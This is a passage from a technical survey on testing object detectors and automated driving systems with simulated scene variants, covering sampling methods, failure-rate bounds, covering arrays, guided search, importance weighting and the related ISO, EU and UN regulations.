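The background alone accounts for almost none of the variation, as measured by its first-order index, but interaction accounts for 28%. This calculation has the same weakness as the earlier one, because one of its four scores comes from a single image. It also leaves out the variation between images within a scenario.

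The usual sampling method needs N(d + 2) scores for d axes, where N is the number of base samples. The wireless paper uses N = 8,192, which takes almost no computing time because its model is a set of formulas. With five axes in a driving simulator, the same N requires 57,344 images, or about 32 hours of rendering at two seconds each. *GAS* (2022) reduces computing time for a simulated vehicle by replacing the slow model, including its perception network, with a faster approximation. If engineers change the network, they must rebuild the approximation.

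Driving researchers already use indices of this kind. *A Sensitivity Analysis Approach for Evaluating a Radar Simulation for Virtual Testing* (2020) applied a variance-based method to a simulated radar and an algorithm that groups its detections. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) recommends such methods for tracing uncertainty in a simulation's results back to its inputs and their interactions.

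The indices depend on the distribution of each axis, so doubling the range of the pose noise will usually increase its share of the variance. They also don't show which values cause the errors. *From Heat Stress to Perception* (2026), a study of how people sense heat, gives the standard definition, which assumes independent inputs. Scenic's requirements can violate this assumption, for example by rejecting wide cars near the edge of a road. The variance then no longer divides cleanly among the axes.

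### Attributing misses in real driving data

Features also interact in recorded traffic, but researchers can't set them one by one. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on three real driving datasets with about 400,000 labelled objects. For each object, they recorded whether both detectors, one of them or neither found it. They then trained a model to predict this outcome from features such as the object's distance, direction, category and size, and the number of lidar points on it.

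Cao and colleagues explained the predictions using Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when its value becomes known, taken over every order in which the features could become known. The interaction between distance and the number of lidar points had an average size of 0.087, compared with 0.049 for the separate effect of viewing direction. They conclude that an object that is far away and also has few lidar points is harder to detect than the two separate effects would suggest. However, the 0.087 is an average of absolute values, so it shows that the interaction is large but not whether it makes detection harder.

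Their results also show that an overall ranking of features can mislead. Across all objects, the most important features were the number of lidar points, then distance, then category. This order did not hold in any of the four distance zones. The number of points mattered most within 10 metres, category from 10 to 30 metres, and the object's size from 30 to 50 metres. Distance mattered most only beyond 50 metres, and within 10 metres it came fourth. The overall ranking mixes the large differences between zones with the smaller effect of distance inside each zone.

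These attributions are weaker evidence of causes than a controlled change to a scene. Distant objects receive fewer lidar points, so the prediction model can partly use distance in place of point count, or the reverse. The Shapley values also explain the prediction model, which was only moderately accurate (an average F1 of 0.69 over the four outcomes) and did not include weather or lighting as features. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) similarly objects to analysing errors after the fact, when several conditions have changed together, and instead generates images in which only one attribute changes.

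Cao and colleagues count only missed objects, not false detections. They would count the image of the misread Dominator as a success, because the network found the real car.

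## Choosing variants and measuring what they cover

Even a short list of axes allows far more variants than a tester can render, so the tester has to choose a sample. If the sample is random and a detector makes no mistakes on 150 variants, the tester can put an upper limit on how often it fails. The same result on 150 hand-picked variants shows little about the others.

### Random sampling and clean runs

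A Scenic program produces a random sample by default, because each variant is an independent draw from the scenario's distribution. Let p be the detector's failure rate under that distribution. The probability that n variants all pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ

After n clean results, a tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that makes this probability smaller than 5%. The highest failure rate still possible is

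p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

When Fremont and colleagues varied the model and colour of the misread car, the network found the real car in all 150 images. So with 95% confidence, it misses the car in at most about 2% of such variants. One miss would have raised this bound to 3.1%.

Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean variants, or 100 minutes of rendering at two seconds per image. A bound of 0.001% takes 300,000 variants, or about a week of rendering.

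The formula doesn't include the number of axes, so 3,000 variants support the same bound whether the program varies two features or twenty. None of the other methods has this advantage. But the bound holds only for the distribution the tester sampled, with invalid scenes removed. If the program makes buses rare, the detector's performance on buses hardly affects the result. The variants must also be new to the detector. If engineers retrain it after a failure and rerun the same 150 variants, a clean result no longer supports the 2% bound.

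A detector can also have a low failure rate and still always fail in one condition. Suppose a program chooses uniformly among 14 weather types, 13 car models and 8 times of day, which gives 1,456 combinations. A detector that always fails on one combination and never on the others has a failure rate of 0.07%. In a test of 3,000 random variants, there is a 13% chance that this combination never comes up and the detector passes.

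Random sampling is also a slow way to locate rare failures. *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025) tests driving systems and tries to outline the hazardous regions of a scenario from sampled points. It reports that with four varying parameters, random search found almost no hazardous points, and the outlines scored only 0.029 out of 1.

### Grids and evenly spread points

Random points form clusters and leave gaps. Suppose the observed car can be anywhere from 5 to 30 metres away. If a tester draws 150 distances at random, the largest gap between neighbouring distances will average about 0.9 metres. If the tester spaces them evenly, every gap is 0.17 metres, so even spacing is clearly better for finding a blind spot at a particular distance.

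A grid spaces values evenly along several axes, but the number of images grows quickly. Ten values on each of five axes require 100,000 images, or about 56 hours of rendering, and halving the spacing on every axis multiplies both figures by 32. A grid also repeats values. If distance is one of three axes with ten values each, the 1,000 images test only ten distances, each a hundred times, and most of them are redundant if distance is the only feature that matters.

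Low-discrepancy sequences spread points evenly without repeating values. The best known is the Halton sequence, which *ANTI-CARLA* (2022), a testing framework for driving systems, offers alongside random and grid search. It uses a different number base for each axis, and the bases share no common factor. To get the values for an axis with base 2, the tester writes 1, 2, 3 and so on in binary and mirrors the digits behind the point. This gives

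1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, 3/8, 7/8, 1/16, ...

Each new value falls into one of the larger remaining gaps. Base 3 gives 1/3, 2/3, 1/9, 4/9 and so on for the next axis. The first variant uses (1/2, 1/3), the second (1/4, 2/3) and the third (3/4, 1/9), with each value scaled to the range of its axis.

In their 2017 work on car detectors, Dreossi and colleagues measure evenness by discrepancy. For a box J in the space of features and a set of m points, it is

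D(J) = | (number of points in J) / m − volume of J |

where the whole space has volume 1. Half of the space should contain half of the points. The first eight base-2 values put exactly four in each half, so the discrepancy of either half is 0. Eight random values have a 29% chance of leaving two or fewer in one of the halves, which is a discrepancy of at least 0.25. The star-discrepancy of the set is the largest value of D(J) over all boxes, usually restricted to boxes with a corner at the origin.

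Dreossi and colleagues used a Halton sequence to generate 1,000 images of a Honda Civic on a country road. SqueezeDet generally did well but had a blind spot for cars in the middle of the road on the right. Yolo, a general-purpose detector, had a blind spot on the far left, and its boxes became less accurate as the car moved away. Because the sample points were evenly spread, a cluster of bad scores on the map reflected poor detection in that region rather than heavier sampling.

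If a detector passes every test on evenly spread points, that limits how large a box-shaped blind spot can be. *Paracosm* (Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues, 2019) measures the spread by dispersion, the volume of the largest box that contains no test. Any larger box contains at least one test, so a detector that fails everywhere inside it would fail that test. This limit doesn't depend on how likely each variant is, but a small or oddly shaped blind spot can still fit between the points.

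Covering the space evenly is harder with more axes. The fifth and sixth axes of a Halton sequence normally use bases 11 and 13, and its first ten points on these axes are (1/11, 1/13), (2/11, 2/13) and so on. The two features rise together, so a tester with ten images could not separate their effects. Scrambling the digits reduces this correlation.

Even spacing doesn't necessarily find more failures either. *FATE-VLA* (2026) compared random sampling with a sampler that keeps its tests far apart, using both to test robot-control models. The two failure rates differed by only 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points, excluding a model so weak that every method found failures easily.

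Car models and weather types have no natural order, so a tester can't space them evenly but can use each one equally often. *ALLUDE* (2026), a study of attacks on object detectors in CARLA, does this with Latin hypercube sampling. The study used 4 attack methods, 10 combinations of scene and object, 5 camera paths, 9 weather conditions and 3 detectors. The researchers ran 100 of the 5,400 possible combinations. In 14 of the 100, the detector missed the object before any attack, because of the weather and the camera's path.

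Balancing the values on each axis does not balance the pairs of values across axes. If each axis was shuffled independently, about 26 of the 90 pairs of scene and weather would have been missing from the 100 runs.

### Covering every pair or triple

Combinatorial testing guarantees that such pairs occur. The tester lists a few values for each axis and builds a covering array, a small set of tests in which every combination of values on any t axes appears at least once. With t = 2 it covers all pairs, and with t = 3 all triples. For three axes with two values each, four tests cover every pair:

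| Test | Weather | Time | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sunny | noon | grey |
| 2 | sunny | midnight | red |
| 3 | rain | noon | red |
| 4 | rain | midnight | grey |

The four tests combine rain with both noon and midnight, and with both grey and red. They also combine every other value with each value of the other two factors. Testing all eight combinations would take twice as many tests.

The saving is much larger with more axes. Suppose a tester takes the 14 weather types and 13 car models available to Fremont and colleagues and adds 8 times of day, 6 colours, 5 distances and 8 viewing angles. The full number of combinations is

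14 × 13 × 8 × 6 × 5 × 8 = 349,440

Each test combines one weather setting with one car model. There are 14 × 13 = 182 such combinations, so covering all pairs of parameter values takes at least 182 tests. Covering all triples takes at least 14 × 13 × 8 = 1,456 tests, because the largest group of triples combines weather, model and either time or angle.

| What the tests cover | Number of tests | Rendering at two seconds each |
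|---|---|---|
| every pair | at least 182 | 6 minutes |
| every triple | at least 1,456 | 49 minutes |
| every combination | 349,440 | 8 days |

The array that a program actually finds may be somewhat larger than these minimums.

Random variants also cover pairs, but it takes more of them. A random set of 182 variants contains only about 63% of the pairs of weather and model, and a 95% chance of including every pair of values requires about 1,500. Majumdar and colleagues prove that, for axes with two values, the number of random tests needed for such coverage grows only with the logarithm of the number of axes. They therefore use random sampling for discrete features and evenly spread points for continuous ones.

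Covering arrays are therefore less useful when images take little compute to generate, because the 3,000 random variants that bound the failure rate at 0.1% will almost certainly contain every pair as well. An array is most useful when each test takes a lot of compute, or when the tester wants to cover all triples.

*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) argues that the method suits object detectors, because a network may be sensitive to a combination of object properties missing from its training data. Its tool, Sim-ATAV, uses a covering array for discrete features and then searches the continuous ones for failures, an approach first presented in *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018). *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes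 a method for classifiers that uses an array to choose which known objects to paste together into composite pictures. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) mentions k-projection coverage, which uses expert knowledge to limit the number of combinations.

### What a covering array misses

The four tests above never show a red car in the rain at midnight. If the detector fails only on that combination, it passes all four. In the six-axis example, each test contains 20 triples, so an array of 182 tests contains at most 3,640 of the 13,388 triples, or 27%. Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) point out in *TestifAI* that combinatorial testing assumes that most failures depend on only a few features. That may not hold for car detectors. For example, one of the failure rules learned from SqueezeDet's errors specified the models of three cars as well as certain colours.

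An array may also contain a harmful pair that the tests miss. Many pairs occur in only one test, with only one value of each other axis. If rain makes the detector miss 30% of buses, a single image of a bus in rain will pass 70% of the time. Rendering each test ten times with pose noise reduces the chance that every image passes to about 3%, if the noise changes the outcome independently each time.

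A failed test doesn't identify the cause of the failure. Each test in the six-axis example contains 15 pairs, and the tester has to use the tests that passed, or run new ones, to narrow them down. Coverage also refers only to the listed values. An array with distances of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 metres can't reveal a blind spot at 12 metres, or anything about a feature that isn't listed.

The division into axes also affects what covering every pair guarantees. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about pictures, compares two ways of dividing the same set of changes. If all versions of an image form one axis and all versions of the question another, covering every pair requires every combination of the two. If the type and severity of each change are separate axes, a smaller array suffices, but it covers fewer combinations. Similarly, *Grand Theft Auto V* has a single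 weather axis, so covering every pair shows each car model in every type of weather. CARLA has separate settings for cloud, rain and fog, so covering every pair shows each car model in heavy rain and in dense fog, but perhaps never in both at once.

Some tools measure coverage inside the network instead, for example by the share of units that the test images activate. But *M$^3$-Test* notes that a later evaluation found that raising this coverage does not reliably expose more defects.

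Arif and colleagues try to predict the results for untested combinations. They test image and text classifiers under changes such as blur and contrast, each at six levels of severity, including zero. Three such changes give 216 combinations: one with no change, 15 with one, 75 with two and 125 with all three. Their method runs the 91 combinations with at most two changes and predicts the results for the other 125.

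If the changes acted independently, a classifier that gets 90% of images right under one change and 80% under another would get 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% right under both. Because changes often interact, Arif and colleagues instead train a random forest on the results for one and two changes to estimate overall robustness to three and four. Its error was below 7%, and the method needed 60 to 80% fewer runs of the classifier. However, the forest's training data contains no examples of failures that occur only when three changes are combined.

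### Guided search

A guided search uses the detector's scores on earlier variants to decide what to render next. The methods described so far don't use those scores, and some, such as covering arrays, fix every variant in advance. The VerifAI toolkit (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) includes both kinds of method. Given a system, a description of its environment (often a Scenic program) and a property that the system should satisfy, it searches for scenes in which the system violates that property. It stores each failure and its features in an "error table", which an engineer can search for features that the failures share.

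One of its guided methods, cross-entropy sampling, starts from a distribution over the features. It draws a batch of variants, picks those on which the detector scores worst, shifts the distribution towards them and draws again. After a few rounds, most draws come from regions where the detector does badly.

Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model that predicts the score of any untested variant and how uncertain that prediction is. In the version that the 2017 detector study proposes, the next variant is the one with the lowest value of

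μ − √β · σ

where μ is the predicted score, σ its uncertainty and β a constant. Suppose one variant has a predicted score of 0.6 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and another has 0.7 with an uncertainty of 0.2. If √β = 2, their values are 0.5 and 0.3, so the search renders the second, although its predicted score is better. A larger β makes the search explore more, and a smaller one keeps it near known failures.

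In one VerifAI experiment, a simulated car had to drive around traffic cones and a broken-down vehicle. The search could change the positions and headings of all objects, the vehicle's colour, and the car's speed and reaction time. It found a scene in which the SqueezeDet-based network failed to detect the cones in front of an orange vehicle, and the car changed lanes too late and crashed. Changing only the vehicle's colour would show whether it caused the network to miss the cones.

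A later version of VerifAI can search for scenes in which a model performs badly on several measures at once, as *A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction Models in Simulation* (2021) explains. For a car detector, these measures could be precision and recall.

In *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues (2022) compared several sampling methods on a complete driving system in CARLA. They varied the road, rain, cloud, time of day and traffic, and added camera faults. The share of scenes that counted as high-risk was 56% for a grid, 66% for random sampling, 71% for a Halton sequence, 83% for a method that samples near risky scenes, and 92% for a form of Bayesian optimisation, which also took longer to run. However, only the last two methods limited how much rain, cloud and other conditions could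 change from one scene to the next, so some of the difference may come from these limits rather than from the methods' use of feedback from earlier scenes.

Sorokin and Friedl (2026), in *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, tested perception alone, although the camera faces the inside of the car. They rendered scenes with drivers, seat belts, luggage and child seats, and asked vision-language models (which take images and text) questions about each picture. They compared random scenes with those generated by a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the scenes that produced the worst answers. The table gives the percentage of scenes that counted as failures under two definitions of failure.

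| Model | Any wrong answer: random | Any wrong answer: search | Score threshold 0.8: random | Score threshold 0.8: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 71.7 | 88.2 | 1.8 | 10.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 38.2 | 60.0 | 1.5 | 15.2 |
| BMW prototype | 37.2 | 66.5 | 5.7 | 20.8 |
| BMW prototype, lighter version | 30.0 | 61.7 | 2.3 | 14.2 |

The search's relative advantage over random sampling was largest for the more serious failures, which random sampling rarely found. For Gemini, the search found them ten times as often.

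In the question-answering tests, the search was not much better than random sampling at finding different kinds of failure. Sorokin and Friedl grouped the failing images by similarity, and both methods reached at least 95% of the groups for every model. When the models had to write captions, the search reached more groups than random sampling, for example 86% against 24% for Gemini. But it also tested more scenes per run, about 167 compared with 113, which probably explains part of the gap.

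A search can also return the same failure repeatedly. *DreamTest* (2026), which tests learned driving agents among others, uses a learned imitation of the simulator to select 50 scenes to run in the simulator itself. On DonkeyCar, a small simulated car, a genetic algorithm produced 36.8 failures per run on average, of which 33.0 were exact repeats. The other 3.8 came almost entirely from one group of similar failures. Ranking candidate scenes by their predicted risk gave 12.2 new failures from 4.8 groups. A tester should therefore remove duplicates before counting failures.

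### From a share of failures to a failure rate

Even without duplicates, the share of failures in a guided search is not a failure rate, because the algorithm selects which scenes to test. In Sorokin and Friedl's tests, the lighter BMW prototype gave a wrong answer on 30.0% of random scenes, which estimates its failure rate under the distribution those scenes were drawn from. In the guided search, the share was 61.7%.

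Readers can't always tell whether a reported failure count can be used to estimate a failure rate. The VerifAI paper reports that a controller balancing a pole failed in 38 of 1,000 trials. It describes the trial settings as randomly sampled in one passage and as guided by the controller's reward in another. If they were random, the failure rate is about 3.8%, with a margin of error of 1.2 percentage points. If the reward guided them, the 38 failures show only that some settings make the controller fail.

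A tester who knows the probability with which the search drew each variant can correct for its preferences. Let p(x) be the probability (or density) of variant x under the original scenario, q(x) its probability under the search, and f(x) a number that is 1 if the detector fails on x and 0 otherwise. The failure rate is then approximately

(1/n) · Σ f(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

The ratio p/q is an importance weight. It gives less influence to variants the search drew too often and more to those it drew too rarely.

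Suppose a scenario chooses equally among 13 car models. Because the Dominator has caused failures, a search uses it in half of its variants and divides the other half equally among the other 12 models. In 200 variants, the detector fails on 60 of the 100 Dominators and 5 of the 100 other cars.

| | Dominator | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in the scenario, each model | 1/13 | 1/13 |
| Probability in the search, each model | 1/2 | 1/24 |
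| Weight | 0.154 | 1.846 |
| Failures | 60 | 5 |
| Weighted failures | 9.2 | 9.2 |

The raw share of failures is 65/200, or 32.5%. The weighted rate is (9.2 + 9.2)/200, or 9.2%.

The search found 65 failures where random sampling would have found about 18, but the standard error of the estimated failure rate is 2.0 points with either method, because five failures on rarely drawn models account for half of the search's estimate. Weighting makes the estimate more precise when the models the search favors account for nearly all the failures. If only Dominators failed, the tester would need about a ninth as many images as with random sampling for the same precision.

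The correction fails if the search never draws a kind of variant on which the detector fails, because reweighting can't account for failures that were never observed. To prevent this, the tester can draw a fifth of the variants from the original scenario throughout the search. Every variant is then at least a fifth as likely as it was originally, so no weight exceeds 5.

Scenic rejects scenes that violate its requirements, which rescales both p and q by amounts that the tester may not know. If q stays fixed, dividing the weighted failures by the sum of all the weights, instead of by n, cancels these amounts.

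Cross-entropy sampling suits this correction because it draws variants from an explicit distribution in every round, which the tester can save with each variant. Bayesian optimisation usually picks the single variant that looks most promising, so there is no q to divide by. After such a search, the tester needs a separate random sample to estimate the failure rate.

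## What the variants leave untested

With the right sample or weights, a tester can estimate how often the model fails on the scenes any Scenic program generates. Those scenes differ from the situations a car meets on the road, and the differences below would remain even if the simulator's images were indistinguishable from photographs.

### Features that the program cannot set

A Scenic program can vary only what the simulator lets outside programs control. In *Grand Theft Auto V*, Kim and colleagues could set the time, the weather and a few properties of each car, but not whether its brake lights were on, its boot was open or a bicycle was strapped to its back. A detector might mistake the bicycle for a cyclist, but these tests could not reveal that error.

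Fremont and colleagues used 13 car models and mapped only part of the game's world. Their library for the game defines one type of object, the car. By comparison, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles, lists examples of objects for manufacturers to consider, including motorcycles, cyclists, pedestrians, animals, debris, shopping carts and other vehicles' turn signals.

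Features that vary without the program setting them, such as the game's extra pedestrians, can at least affect the scores. If a feature never varies, the tester can't detect its effect from the scores and has to learn about the feature from another source, such as accident reports or footage from real cars.

Removing unwanted images can also remove situations that occur in real driving. Fremont and colleagues discarded their images of cars on pavements, but drivers in many cities park there, and a detector has to recognise their cars. Scenic also requires every car to be on the road by default, which excludes cars in driveways and on verges unless the tester writes a separate scenario for them.

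### Unrelated failures

Variations on one failure test the model on scenes similar to that failure. A tester who studied only the nine variations on the misread car would have learned a lot about one kind of false detection and almost nothing about SqueezeDet's other weaknesses. SqueezeDet missed a larger share of cars on general scenes than in these variations, which barely revealed the problem. None of the nine was designed to test its lower precision on rainy nights.

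To find unrelated failures, the tester has to go back to a broad scenario and collect new ones. Sorting them by type gives a rough idea of how much remains undiscovered. If *k* types of failure each occurred exactly once in *n* random images, the probability that the next image shows a new type is approximately

k / n

The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next image shows a new type of failure is the number of types seen only once divided by the number of images. With 2,000 images and six types seen only once, it is 0.3%, or about one new type every 330 images. The result depends on how finely the tester sorts the failures, and it covers only failures that the program can produce.

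### How often each condition occurs on the road

The tester also decides how often each condition occurs, sometimes without noticing. According to Kim and colleagues, any feature that a program doesn't specify is drawn uniformly from its range. Three of the game's 14 weather types are snowy (light snow, snow and blizzard), so a uniform choice puts at least 21% of the images in snow. The game's city is modelled on Los Angeles, where it almost never snows.

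Suppose a detector fails on 30% of images with snow and 5% of the others. With uniform weather, its failure rate is

3/14 × 30% + 11/14 × 5% ≈ 10.4%

If snow fell only 1% of the time, the same detector's failure rate would be 5.3%. Fremont and colleagues used the same game but made rain less likely than sunshine by default, so average scores from the two studies would not be comparable even for the same network.

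Colour has a similar problem. Kim and colleagues list the red, green and blue values as three separate ranges from 0 to 255. If a program draws each value uniformly, all three lie within 20 of one another in only about 2% of cases. Most real cars are white, black, grey or silver, colours whose three values are close together, so such a program would very rarely produce them.

Conditions on the road tend to occur together, so correcting each feature separately isn't enough. In heavy rain, drivers switch on their headlights, slow down and leave larger gaps. A program that draws weather and distance independently will generate rainy scenes with the gaps of a dry day. Fremont and colleagues suggest that a tester could use data to learn a distribution, such as that of the distance between two cars. This would help with common conditions, but the rare combinations that a tester often cares about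 will have few measurements.

### What a single image leaves out

A driving system processes a stream of images, and a tracking module usually combines the detections over time. Suppose the tracker accepts a car once the detector has found it in at least three of five consecutive images, and the detector misses cars in 10% of images. If the misses are independent, the tracker fails to accept a car in

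0.1⁵ + 5 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴ + 10 × 0.9² × 0.1³ ≈ 0.9%

of cases. But if the detector always misses one car model, which makes up 10% of traffic, the tracker never accepts those cars, and it fails in 10% of cases. A test on unrelated single images gives a recall of 90% either way.

Scene variation can help distinguish brief errors from persistent ones. If pose noise removes an error in most variants, the error will probably disappear after a frame or two as the cars move. An error that depends on the car model is more likely to persist. The tester would have to render a moving sequence to confirm this.

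Other sensors can also correct an error or introduce one. Lidar returns from an empty stretch of road could stop the system from accepting a car that the camera detector falsely detects there. But a system that gives lidar too much weight may reject a real car that the camera detected because it returned few lidar points. The detector's own score does not depend on how the system combines its sensors.

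Precision and recall don't measure how much an error matters to the planner. A falsely detected car on the pavement may have no effect, while one in the ego car's lane could cause emergency braking. A detection that counts as correct can also give the planner the wrong distance. Suppose a camera mounted 1.5 m above the road produces the 1,920-pixel image from the earlier examples, and the system estimates a car's distance from the lower edge of its box. On flat ground, a car 30 m away meets the road about 57 pixels below the horizon. If the lower edge of the box is 5 pixels too high, the estimated distance becomes 32.9 m. For a car 1.4 m tall, the IoU is still about 0.91, so the test counts this box as correct.

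### A moving test in CARLA

Fremont and colleagues also used Scenic to test a moving car in the CARLA simulator. The agent driving it could follow lanes, obey traffic lights and avoid collisions. It had a planner and a controller but no perception component, so it must have received the positions of other cars from the simulator.

In every run, the agent approached a junction to turn right. The light turned green for it, but a car on the crossing road ran a red light, and the agent had to decide whether to yield or turn. Three things varied:

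- the distance between the two cars at which the light changed, from 10 to 20 m
- the speed of the crossing car, from 5 to 12 m/s
- the junction, chosen at random from the four-way junctions on the map

The researchers required the agent to stay more than 5 m from the crossing car at all times. They wrote this rule in Metric Temporal Logic, a formal notation for conditions that must hold over time, and VerifAI calculated how clearly each run satisfied it. For a rule of this kind, the usual measure is

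ρ = (smallest distance during the run) − 5 m

If the smallest distance between the cars is 7 m, ρ is 2; if it is 4 m, ρ is −1 and the run counts as a violation, even though the cars may not have crashed. How serious a violation is also depends on whether the distance is measured between the cars' centres or their nearest points.

The researchers ran the same program 2,000 times on each of two maps, Town05 and Town03. The agent broke the rule in about 21% of runs on Town05 and 17% on Town03. The margin of error on the difference is about 2.4 percentage points, so the four-point gap is probably not due to chance. But it may reflect a different mix of junctions, because the agent did much better at some junctions than at others.

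The planner failed most often at junctions with four-lane arms and a turning radius of about 6.5 m. When the researchers retested these junctions, the two cars often merged into the same lane at the same time, whereas at other junctions one car tended to finish its manoeuvre first. Even if a car detector labelled every image of this situation correctly, the planner might still turn into the other car's path.

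The distance at which the light changed had the largest effect on the result. Fremont and colleagues report that most failures occurred when this distance was 15 to 25 m, but they give its range as 10 to 20 m. One of the two ranges must be wrong or refer to a different distance.

The figures of 21% and 17% apply only to right turns during which another driver runs a red light, as happened in every run. If that happened in one of every 100,000 right turns, a 21% violation rate would mean one violation in about 480,000 turns. The figures also depend on how the researchers programmed the other driver, who slowed down to keep a minimum distance from any car in front. A more aggressive driver would probably have produced more violations.

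Adding a perception model could change the results considerably. The crossing car moves at 12 m/s, so if it is detected half a second late, it will have travelled 6 m, which could use up more than the whole 5 m margin. One of the Scenic paper's two experiments tests perception without any driving, and the other tests a driving agent that doesn't use a perception model, so neither can show how such a delay would affect the agent. Fremont and colleagues mention two later industrial studies of larger systems, the Apollo driving platform and an aircraft navigation system from Boeing.

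Each run of a whole-system test takes longer than rendering one image, and a violation could come from the detector, the tracker, the planner or the controller. Engineers who suspect the detector will still want to save the frame where it failed and vary that scene separately.

### What the standards ask for

Several international standards cover parts of this problem. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise even when no component has broken down, such as when a camera system fails to recognise a car in low sun. It classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers must test the known hazardous scenarios and provide evidence that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptably low.

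Varying a known failure mainly helps with the first task, because it shows how far a known hazard extends. It can also uncover an unknown hazard if a new combination of values makes the detector fail. But it can't uncover hazards that depend on features missing from the program, so it is not enough for the second task.

ISO 34502 describes a scenario-based framework for evaluating safety. It distinguishes between risks from perception, surrounding traffic and vehicle control. Single-image variation addresses the perception risks, while the CARLA experiment addresses mainly the traffic risks. ISO 34505 covers the next step, evaluating scenarios and deriving test cases from them.

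ISO/PAS 8800, a preliminary standard (formally a "publicly available specification") published in December 2024, covers the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Developers who follow it justify the data they use to train and test a model, including how well the data represent the conditions of use. A tester using Scenic would therefore document the ranges and distributions in the program and the reasons for choosing them. These standards provide a structure for a safety argument, but none of them sets a number of variants that is sufficient in every case.

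### European Union rules

Regulation 2022/1426 has been in force since 2022, and the current version dates from 24 March 2026. It sets a minimum list of traffic scenarios, with numerical limits mostly for speeds, distances and times. For example, suppose a car cuts in front of an automated vehicle that is driving 60 km/h faster and whose passengers are all wearing seat belts. The automated vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to impact is more than

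16.7 / (2 × 6) + 0.1 + 0.3 / 2 ≈ 1.64 s

Here 16.7 m/s is the speed difference, 6 m/s² is the maximum braking, 0.1 s is the time to start braking, and 0.3 s is the time the brakes take to reach full force. The requirement applies in all environmental conditions, but only if the other car was visible for at least 0.72 s before it cut in. The formula doesn't include the other car's colour or the background. A manufacturer that wants to know whether these affect detection has to vary them in its own tests.

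Manufacturers must generate further scenarios to cover reasonably foreseeable critical situations within the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is meant to work. The European Commission gives heavy rain and low sun shining into cameras as examples of critical conditions. It requires manufacturers to document how they generated the scenarios and to support their assumptions with evidence, such as recorded traffic or accident data, but they should not limit the parameters of critical scenarios to values already seen in databases. This addresses part of the frequency problem, because manufacturers have to justify the distributions they chose.

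The rules are much less specific about coverage. Approval authorities check that the tests cover the chosen scenarios reasonably well, and they may set minimum coverage thresholds to assess the results, but the regulation doesn't prescribe a threshold. It accepts simulation, especially for scenarios that are difficult to test on a track or a road, if the manufacturer compares the results with physical tests, but simulation can't replace the required physical tests.

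In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added detailed tests for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. It also made it possible to approve such cars in unlimited numbers. Other driverless vehicles remained limited to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type each year under a small-series scheme.

One of the new tests resembles varying a car's local position in Scenic. The tester places the "smallest relevant object" in the vehicle's path at eight kinds of location, including behind a curve, in the centre of a parking space and near the top of a downward ramp. The vehicle must stop each time. The manufacturer specifies this object, which the rules define as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. The test therefore checks whether the system detects this object in different places, but not whether it would detect a smaller one. The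 approval authority can require additional conditions.

### The UN rules

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted its first global rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). There are two sets of rules because countries belong to different international agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The other set is a Global Technical Regulation, which is not automatically national law. Each country that has signed the relevant agreement is expected to start incorporating all or part of that regulation into its own rules, or to explain why it can't, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency.

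UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show their systems are safe "through simulation, track testing, and real-world trials". Virtual test tools must meet credibility criteria, and manufacturers must monitor their vehicles after sale. But according to the session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), the drafts relied more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe) and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

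Much therefore depends on how assessors interpret the rules. A UN working party was still discussing a revised guidance document in September 2026. One proposal for it, the European Commission's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), concerns tests of how a system responds when it can no longer drive normally. The proposal encourages manufacturers to explain their choice of scenarios and justify the number, but removes an earlier reference to statistical methods for assessing sample size. That would make it easier for a manufacturer to defend a small set of scenarios without statistical evidence.

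Another proposal would give assessors more scope to vary scenes themselves. In *ADS* (2026), the engineering organisation SAE suggested in April that assessors could request evidence on scenarios missing from a manufacturer's tests. They could also change the initial conditions, parameter ranges or environmental assumptions of scenarios the manufacturer had already tested. This would be a useful check on locality and on the manufacturer's choice of ranges, because someone other than the manufacturer would choose the new variants.

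The Netherlands has proposed regulating vehicle AI mainly through companies' internal processes. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists the proposal for a UN meeting in late October 2026. The proposal would cover data, model development, testing and monitoring, but avoid AI test procedures for specific products. Under such rules, an assessor might check whether a company has a sound method for choosing variants, but not set any variants that the model must pass.

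The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the UN rules, but its advocacy director described them in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* as the start of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

### Variants and road miles

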